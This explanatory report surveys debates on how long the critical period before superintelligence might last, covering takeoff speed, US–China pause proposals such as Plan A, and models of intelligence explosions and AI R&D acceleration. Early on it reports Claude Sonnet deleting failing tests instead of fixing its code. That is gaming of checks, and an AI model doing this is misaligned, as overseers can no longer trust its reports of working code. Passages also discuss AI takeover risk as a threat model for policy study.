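Yudkowsky argued that a slower takeoff would not solve the main problem. He imagined a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. The citizens can learn a lot from the baby dragon, but they can't find out how the adult behaves until it is too late to correct a mistake. This is true whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow up. He doubted that even two-thirds of the methods researchers developed on weaker AI would still work on AI that could take over, and he thought two-thirds wouldn't be enough.

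The critic accepted that no test can remove all the risk, but said this doesn't make failure likely, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. If safety methods kept working as AI gradually improved, it would be odd for them all to fail at exactly the level where AI became able to take over. Yudkowsky replied that the methods were already failing. Claude Sonnet had been deleting tests that its code didn't pass instead of fixing the code, and nobody had paused development to find a solution.

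The dragon example shows that there will be an untested step at any speed, but not how likely people are to fail at it, which could well depend on how long they have had to prepare. MIRI's claim that speed doesn't affect the outcome therefore depends on its belief that alignment is too hard to solve with a few more years of near-human AI. Yudkowsky acknowledged that someone optimistic about the technical problem but not about how society would behave might favour a different policy. If researchers needed only a couple of extra years to test their methods, a measure less drastic than a complete shutdown could give them that time.

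The change the critic estimates would be large, but it might not settle whether to stop. Someone who put the chance of takeover at 90 per cent and then divided it by three would still have an estimate of 30 per cent. MIRI's governance researchers consider a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable.

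## The time left for rivals and governments to respond

On the governance view, the critical period is the time a government has left to act or to answer a rival, also called the response window. For example, MIRI's proposed halt would only work if governments acted before anyone built superintelligence. Governments can shorten this window by racing or lengthen it by agreeing to slow down.

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht places the critical period between the wide use of human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence. Leicht expects this period to last years, setting aside the possibility of a rapid intelligence explosion. Politicians would finally take proposals about superintelligence seriously, but while AI was displacing office workers and frightening countries that had no access to it. Leicht therefore wants governments to prepare for those disruptions now and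 hire people who understand AI, instead of drafting detailed rules for systems nobody has seen.

### What officials do when time seems short

RAND has tried to find out how officials would use the time they had to respond. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, participants spend two hours advising the U.S. president during an imaginary crisis. Girven, writing for RAND, reports 52 sessions across nine scenarios.

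*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of one scenario. Participants first read intelligence reports that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had reached what it considered AGI and asked the government for help.

Participants' advice varied with the time they thought they had. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

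All six groups faced the same scenario, so the exercises can't show that a shorter deadline makes people more aggressive. Someone who already fears China might both believe less time is left and prefer tougher measures.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a story in which governments choose a longer period. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI improve under shared rules until 2035, pause once it reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Superintelligence then arrives that year instead of in 2030.

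The project calls this plan a recommendation, not a prediction. It gives the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the main steps:

1. The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
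2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The project expects them to find about 98.5 per cent.
3. They move the chips to data centres that the other side's inspectors can audit.
4. They agree on a limit to what AI can do, and raise it at the same time and rate.
5. They stop at top-expert level and put the AIs to work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres.

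If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue. Life would still change quickly during the slowdown, since the economy would roughly double every year and only 8 per cent of Americans would have jobs by 2036–37.

Waiting much longer would be risky because agreements between rivals tend to fail. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted about two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. A secret project using hidden chips might also catch up after a decade or more, and better hardware would make such projects harder to find.

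*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, cites an estimated chance of about 50 per cent that such a deal collapses or seriously weakens within ten years. It adds a 20 per cent chance that a secret project overtakes the deal's members or forces them to speed up. Given these figures, the author prefers Plan A to a complete halt, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. The team isn't unanimous, though. In a discussion of the announcement, another reply from the project said that Plan S might even be better.

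### If the deal breaks down

The most serious criticism of Plan A is that its failure could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan holds back software while countries keep adding chips. Computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be

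5² = 25 times faster in 2033, and

5⁴ = 625 times faster in 2040.

An explosion that would have taken a year could then take two weeks, or less than a day. One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied that some work can't go faster however many chips a company has. If researchers have to wait a week for the result of an experiment, they can't fit a year of such experiments into a day. The estimate of less than a day is therefore probably too short, but even a 25-fold speed-up, which would shorten a year to two weeks, would leave a government almost no time to respond.

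The plan accounts for this by having American companies build their new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and Chinese companies build theirs in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own data centres before the other could seize them, leaving both with roughly the computing power they had before the deal. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

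Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which succeeds when nobody attacks, the threat has to work even after one side has cheated. The other side must then destroy the cheater's data centres, knowing that it will lose its own. To stop the cheater rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy. A president who spent a few days deciding might act too late. To avoid this delay, Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could decide whether to attack.

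The main alternative to Plan A is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. Plan A favors the opposite because inspectors can guard chips, while algorithms leak to secret projects. Extra chips also let companies use safer methods that need more computing power. But Plan A acknowledges that, without a reliable way to destroy the chips, a failed deal could easily be more dangerous than no deal.

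Other critics doubt that the two governments would agree to a deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington would be least likely to accept the terms that would attract China, such as access to American research and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that kept America far ahead as containment. Inspections can't resolve this disagreement over terms because they only check whether a country is keeping the promises it has made.

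*Introducing Plan A* makes a similar point from China's side, since a country losing a race should welcome an enforced tie. For Washington, Kokotajlo's argument is that America's own AI could turn on it or help a president become a dictator. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so he expects regulating American companies to slow them too.

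*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for explaining how to monitor and destroy chips but hardly saying how countries would settle disputes about what AI to allow. The plan's authors replied that governments could handle these disputes case by case, which would still be better than the present situation, and offered to adopt a better system if someone proposed one. This is a reasonable answer for a first draft, but a long argument about whether a new model breaks the rules could use up much of the time the deal was meant to provide.

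### How long a country has to answer cheating

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to calculate how long a country would have to respond if the other side secretly broke a pause. Gan uses illustrative inputs, several of them from the AI Futures Project, and doesn't offer the results as estimates of what real countries could do.

In Gan's model, takeoff runs from the Automated Coder to TED-AI and takes 18 months at full speed. An index measures capability from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. Because AI speeds up its own development, the index takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and only three more to reach 1.

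The leader has a rival six months behind, which advances through its own research and by copying the leader. (Gan calls the copying "diffusion".) If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs more than six months to catch up. In the simplest version of the model,

catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*,

where *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If copying supplies four-fifths of the progress, *u* is 4 and the catch-up time is about twice the lead, or 12 months.

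Gan took the six and 12 months as inputs and calculated that copying must supply 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. The six months is plausible, since The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* (2026) reports estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by three to seven months. The 81 per cent is much less certain, because Gan inferred it from the model rather than measuring it.

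If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but Gan assumes that their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating later can therefore do research faster and catch up in less time.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

These months count from when the cheating starts, not from when anyone discovers it. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret project would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year later.

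To work out how short the window can get before the agreement fails, Gan gives each country a score for each outcome. Cheating successfully is worth 3.2, a pause that holds is worth 2.5, an open race is worth 1.0, and waiting while the other side gets ahead is worth 0.6. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. With a chance *p* of getting caught, cheating doesn't pay as long as

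1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5,

which means *p* must be at least 32 per cent. A shorter window requires more intensive inspections to keep the same chance of catching a cheater. But cooperation is worth only 1.5 points more than racing, so neither country will spend more than that on inspections. At the cost Gan assumes, they can't afford enough once the window falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

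If inspections cost half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up before it ends. If inspections cost twice as much, the agreement can't start. The original 18.9 months falls to 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its AI programme, and rises to 25.5 if both sides do the same amount of safety research and can verify it.

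None of these dates predicts how long a real treaty would last. Gan had no evidence for some of the values behind the scores, and changing them can change the results a great deal. In Gan's simulation of takeoff, for example, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, twice the risk used in the scores. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let a cheater win than start racing, so its threat to restart is not believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

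The model also assumes that a country that pauses loses its position as soon as its rival passes the point where the country stopped. But in one simulation, the leader waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats, and still reaches TED-AI first. If reaching TED-AI first is what matters, the follower gains little by cheating. When inspections are only just good enough to make cheating not worth the risk, a country that cheats still has a 68 per cent chance of not being caught.

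Plan A differs from Gan's main example in ways that could either shorten or extend the time to respond. It lets China catch up and makes AI research public, and Gan finds that more evenly matched rivals have less time to respond. If the two countries were equal and a secret project needed 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, cooperation would last 12.4 months. If six months of progress were enough, no agreement would work at the assumed cost. But computing power in Plan A grows much more slowly after 2034, doubling every one to three years, so the time to respond would shrink more slowly. Plan A's five-year pause also begins at top-expert level, while Gan's example starts at the Automated Coder.

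### When a longer period is safer

Having more time to respond doesn't necessarily make people safer. Gan separates two kinds of danger, a distinction that *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* traces to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. "State hazard" is the danger per month of having a system at all, like the danger of swimming in freezing water, which adds up with every minute a person stays in. "Step hazard" is the danger of each improvement, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave, like the danger of each step across a minefield.

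If all the danger comes from improvements, going slowly adds none, and it gives researchers longer to prepare for each one. If it comes from having the systems, every extra month adds danger, and delay only helps if safety research reduces the later danger by more. In the simplest pause Gan considers, the total danger is

(*h* ÷ *σ*) × (1 − e^(−*σL*)) + *H* × e^(−*σL*).

Here *L* is the length of the pause in months, *h* is the monthly danger at the start of the pause, *H* is the danger still to come if nobody pauses, and *σ* is the rate at which safety research reduces both. A longer pause lowers the total danger if *h* is smaller than *σ* × *H*.

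Gan sets *H* at 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and *σ* at 0.086, so that a year's pause cuts that chance to 40 per cent. With those numbers, waiting helps if the danger at the start of the pause is below about 12 per cent a month. For a pause at the Automated Coder, Gan's settings put the danger at only about 0.2 per cent a month, so the case for waiting is very strong.

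But under the same settings, a company that had raced almost all the way to TED-AI and stopped there would face a more than 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in the first month. Plan A pauses at about this level of capability, so it relies on countries having done years of safety work before they reach it.

A country can also make the world less safe by slowing down alone. In one of Gan's simulations, a cap on monthly risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe from the leader's AI from 75 to 65 per cent if there is no rival. If a rival is racing, the same cap raises the worldwide chance of a catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. The cap slows the leader near the end, which gives the follower time to reach the most dangerous stage too.

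Even after a two-year joint pause, the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the first country to reach TED-AI can end the danger from the other's systems. The chance is 7 per cent if it can and 79 per cent if it can't.

*Five counterintuitive insights* likewise argues that five years of well-run safety research could reduce the risk more than a ten-year pause at a low level of ability. It puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent if countries carry out a ten-year Plan A well, 50 per cent if they only cap computing power for ten years, and 20 per cent if they don't slow down. These are personal guesses, and the first assumes that the deal goes as planned. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even under Plan A.

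Gan's catastrophe figures leave out the people who die of other causes while they wait for superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes these deaths into account, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Suppose someone has 40 years left to live, but would have 1,000 if superintelligence went well. Even with a 90 per cent chance of immediate death, taking the risk would give them 100 years on average. Bostrom concludes that people alive today should often accept a high chance of catastrophe.

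Waiting can still be worthwhile if it makes AI safer quickly enough. Slightly less than 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year. With a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, another year's delay would let more people alive today reach a good outcome if it lowered that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points. In many of the cases Bostrom models, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

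Bostrom's calculation counts only the interests of people who already exist. In replies to readers of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he said he wouldn't argue that this is the correct view or the one he would take overall. Someone who also cared about future generations could reasonably wait much longer to develop superintelligence, because a catastrophe might prevent those generations from existing.

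Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both favour a pause once AI is very capable, but Plan A takes six years to reach that point and then waits another five. Plan A predicts that AI at the level of top experts will cure many diseases in the meantime. If it did, fewer people would die during the wait, which would weaken Bostrom's argument for hurrying.

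## Would automated research shorten the period to months?

The nine months in *AI 2027*, Cotra's 12 months and the sudden finish in Gan's model all depend on the assumption that AI will make AI research much faster. Automating the research doesn't guarantee that speedup. A company could replace all its researchers with AI, make some quick gains and then find that each further improvement took longer than the last.

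### The feedback condition

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what would have to be true for progress to keep speeding up. They imagine that AI has taken over all of a company's research and that the company then gets no more chips. Progress can then come only from better software, which includes algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. They use the term "software intelligence explosion" for the case where progress still accelerates.

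In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. The AI researchers find the easy ideas first, so each doubling needs more papers than the last. It needs three times as many in the fading case below and one and a half times as many in the accelerating case.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Fading: papers | Fading: months | Accelerating: papers | Accelerating: months |
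|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the work needed for each round grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles each time. In the accelerating case, the rounds get so short that even an unlimited number of them would take only eight months in total. Physical limits on software would stop the acceleration at some point, but nobody knows how far beyond human ability that point is.

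Eth and Davidson summarise the condition with a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. (Lifland's β is the same quantity upside down.) In the simplest version, each doubling takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before.

Suppose software doubles in the first month after AI takes over the research. If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If *r* is 3, they take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Even when *r* is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold within a year, which Eth and Davidson think is very roughly the current pace of AI progress with new chips included. A government that froze the supply of chips when AI took over the research could therefore still face another year of rapid progress.

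### Estimating *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI estimated *r* at 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

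Eth and Davidson thought the true figure for AI was probably between 1 and 4, because these estimates leave out much of what makes models more capable, such as fine-tuning after their main training. They then lowered that range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers in these fields had also been getting more computing power. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 per cent, assuming that nobody added chips or stepped in to slow it down.

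In a follow-up for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, went through the adjustments one at a time:

1. They started from the image recognition figure of 1.4.
2. They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models.
3. They raised it to 4 for improvements that come after the main training.
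4. They cut it to 3, because the company would have no extra chips for experiments.
5. They cut it to 1.7, because each new scale of hardware had given researchers a fresh set of easy discoveries, and this would stop.
6. They cut it to 1.2, because they expected returns to worsen by 2030.

Davidson and Houlden gave this median a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and most of its steps rely on judgement.

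They also estimated the size of the acceleration, assuming an AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Its arrival would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten at about 20 per cent. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. Their model gives about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*.

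The initial jump in speed matters more here than the later acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up makes it double every 11 days. With an *r* of 1.2, and their allowance for researchers duplicating each other's work, the next doubling takes only 3 per cent less time. If *r* were exactly 1 and the pace stayed constant after the jump, a year would still contain about 32 doublings, or eight years of software progress at the old rate. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so this equals four years of AI progress overall. Anyone rejecting the short estimates therefore has to dispute the initial jump as well as *r*.

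The least certain input is how far software could improve before reaching its limits. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden assumed it could improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten, based partly on a guess about how much better than the human brain a learning system could be. One of them accepted in the comments that the range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

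### Experiments need chips

If a company ran a million AI researchers on a fixed number of chips, each would have very little computing power for testing ideas. Experiments already use most of the computing power companies have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024.

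Economists describe this kind of limit with a number, ρ, that measures how well one input can replace another. If ρ is zero or more, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is negative, there is a ceiling. When both inputs count equally, even unlimited research labour can speed up progress by at most

2^(−1/ρ) times.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2, which limits the speed-up to about 30 times even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. With a ρ of −0.5 the limit would be four times, and with −0.1 it would be about a thousand times. A small error in ρ could therefore change the estimated limit greatly.

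Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour replaces computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, the two could substitute for each other. In another, which accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models, they were complements, so a shortage of chips would hold research back.

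One reason to doubt a low ceiling is that computing power per researcher has already changed by orders of magnitude without a shortage of either stopping progress. But this is weaker evidence if the important experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models. Those experiments have grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers may never have been able to run many of them.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives a much lower estimate of *r*. If computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research progress and labour for the rest, adding AI researchers without adding chips helps much less, which cuts *r* about threefold, to below 1. Davidson and Houlden made a far smaller cut for the same problem, from 4 to 3. A threefold cut at that step would have lowered their estimate to 1.3, and the next adjustment would have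 lowered it to 0.75. Whether their model predicts an explosion or a fade therefore depends heavily on how much researchers can do without more chips.

Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around the shortage. As software becomes more efficient, an experiment of a given size needs less computing power. Large experiments may not always be necessary, since OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, or work on prompts and tools that need little computing power to test.

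Small experiments only help if their results carry over to large models. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also need the most computing power to find and test. Eth and Davidson similarly acknowledge that if the best model were a GPT-12, an experiment on something the size of GPT-3 might not be very informative. Their workarounds make it unlikely that progress would stop, but they don't show that *r* would stay above 1.

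### Other sources of delay

AI may also be much better at some parts of research than at others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts" that end when the remaining parts become the bottleneck. Suppose training requires two processes that each account for half the cost. If AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by just under half. Making it a million times cheaper would save almost nothing more. Some improvements also have little room to continue. A program that already runs at half the maximum speed a chip allows can only become twice as fast.

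Training each new model can also take months. Eth and Davidson answer that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run took two months and each later run took a quarter less time than the last, any number of runs would fit into eight months. If each run were a tenth shorter, the runs would take up to 20 months. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their model, their main probabilities changed by no more than two percentage points. Still, the difference between eight months and 20 would matter to anyone planning for a 12-month crunch time.

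Data could be scarce too. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that AI needs real-world experience to learn research skills such as designing experiments and coordinating projects. Davidson thinks companies will pay for whatever data they need, and told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way". Companies can buy more examples of short tasks, but it is less clear that they can quickly buy examples of research projects that take a year to succeed or fail.

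### Tests in the physical world

Many accounts of fast takeoff also involve AI inventing new physical technology. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that these accounts require both that intelligence gives AI a large advantage over other researchers and that the discoveries take little time in absolute terms. A field may meet the first condition but not the second, because a more intelligent researcher can't, for example, make cells grow faster.

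In Luuk's model, an agent tests one hypothesis at a time. With probability *b* it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share *w* of the hypotheses would work, its chance of success on each test is

*b* + (1 − *b*) × *w*.

The advantage of an agent with a *b* of 0.9 over one with a *b* of 0.1 depends on how many of the hypotheses are dead ends:

| Share of hypotheses that work | More intelligent agent succeeds | Less intelligent agent succeeds | Advantage |
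|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 95 per cent | 55 per cent | 1.7 times |
| 10 per cent | 91 per cent | 19 per cent | 4.8 times |
| 1 per cent | 90 per cent | 11 per cent | 8.3 times |

The advantage can't exceed a factor of nine, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1, and it approaches that only when nearly every hypothesis fails. Even then, the more intelligent agent has to wait for its tests. In Luuk's simulations, a physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. An agent that always chose perfectly needed about 9 units of time to make all its discoveries with digital tests and 902 with physical ones. If nine tests are unavoidable and each takes a month, the perfect agent still needs nine months.

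The limit of nine comes from the scores Luuk gave the two agents, so it isn't evidence about how much better a real superintelligence would be. The limit is 1,000 against an agent that chooses almost at random. Intelligence also doesn't affect how long a test takes in the model, but a very capable AI might invent a quicker test or replace some experiments with calculations, as Eth and Davidson expect it to do in AI research.

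Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields. An AI might also need no new discoveries if it already knew enough to cause a catastrophe and lacked only access to the right system. Most AI research is digital, so Luuk's argument is a stronger objection to Bostrom's takeoffs of minutes or days that end in new physical technology than to a software explosion lasting several months.

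### Estimates from 2026

Two papers from autumn 2026 recalculated the strength of the feedback loop. Both put the return to research effort close to 1, the borderline between the loop fading and accelerating.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects to the usual assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a great one. If that were true, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore has two conditions. AI has to take over new research tasks quickly enough, or people will become the bottleneck. It also has to become more efficient quickly enough, or a fixed number of chips won't be able to run enough AI researchers.

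Each condition compares a rate of progress with the growth of research effort, and the result has to be above 1. For new tasks, Tadepalli's estimate is 3.45. For efficiency, it is

0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07,

where 0.92 is the yearly growth rate of efficiency and 0.86 that of research staff, both in logarithmic terms. The 95 per cent range for this ratio is 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments or training, which would make an explosion harder to sustain.

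Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how much more productive research becomes when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without extra chips or people if each point made research about 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's best public model gained 16 points in a little over a year from February 2025, and the company's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were probably too generous. But even a fourfold gain from nothing works out at

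4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold.

This average might hide a recent rise. If productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, each of them would have added about 19 per cent. The threshold is uncertain too, because it is based on the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Another estimate in the same paper is tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. Even the claim that it isn't yet strong enough is tentative, because the inputs are so uncertain.

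### What would settle the question

Much of what AI companies publish about automated research measures input, such as how much code AI writes or how much computing power it uses for research. Output is what the research achieves, such as how much less computing power a company needs to train a model of the same ability. Input could grow tenfold while output only doubled if most of the new AI researchers were waiting for experiments.

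Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines if AI automates more than half of AI research. But this threshold measures how much of the work AI does, and a company could pass it without improving its models any faster. They also want companies to develop standard ways of monitoring how much AI accelerates research, which would be more useful if they tracked both the share of research automated and how fast models improve.

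Several measurements would narrow the disagreement:

- **Efficiency at a fixed level of ability.** Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast this improves would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest. Companies could help by publishing how much computing power they used to train their models since 2024.
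- **The value of more researchers without more chips.** A company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of AI labour and computing power. If doubling the labour alone barely changed what a team discovered, the case for a compute bottleneck would be much stronger. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.
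- **Whether small experiments carry over.** Researchers could test improvements found on small models at a series of larger sizes. If the best ideas only show their value near the size of the leading models, cheap experiments can't replace expensive ones.
- **The gain from each new model.** Similar teams could do the same research with two successive models. This would show how much the newer model adds, which a survey about using AI in general can't do.

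To tell whether progress will keep accelerating, a company would have to time several doublings of efficiency while its supply of chips stayed roughly constant. A sudden jump in output wouldn't be enough, because a speed-up that soon fades can look the same at first. In Eth and Davidson's example, doublings that took 2, 3 and 4.5 months would mean progress was slowing, while doublings of 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months would mean it was accelerating. By the end of the third doubling in the accelerating case, more than half of the eight months would be over.

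## Has the period already begun?

Under some definitions, the critical period starts with events that have already happened, while under others it starts with events that could be years away. People disagree most about the definitions in between, under which the period starts when AI has automated some or all of AI research. Much of the best evidence on these definitions is from October and November 2026.

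### How much AI speeds up research

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Anthropic let it interview staff and see unpublished data, such as benchmark scores for internal models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

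METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put AI's contribution at 1.7 times, which is 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7.

This is a much bigger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips. The speed-up surprised many forecasters. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of one this large by November.

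Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's AI made one jump, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. METR's estimate is still the best evidence on the question, but it covers only one company.

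Staff surveys are weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic used in its February risk report and concluded that the survey showed little, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide too, because the time saved writing code can be lost at other stages of the work. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, describes a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code. A company could have AI review the code, but it would then have to trust those reviews.

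### How long a task AI can finish

METR's best-known measurement is the "time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January she had guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By November, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

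The measurement becomes less precise as the horizon gets longer. For Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and it had often guessed how long people would take instead of timing them. Once a model can do nearly every task in the set, the set can't measure how much more the model could do.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The new task set has longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that depend on judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

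This fits Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes it easier to train AI on them. Deciding what to test is a large part of AI research, so the failed evaluations are better evidence of how close AI is to doing the whole job than another doubling of the horizon would be.

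Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He extrapolates from METR's data to estimate that the best AI in September could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

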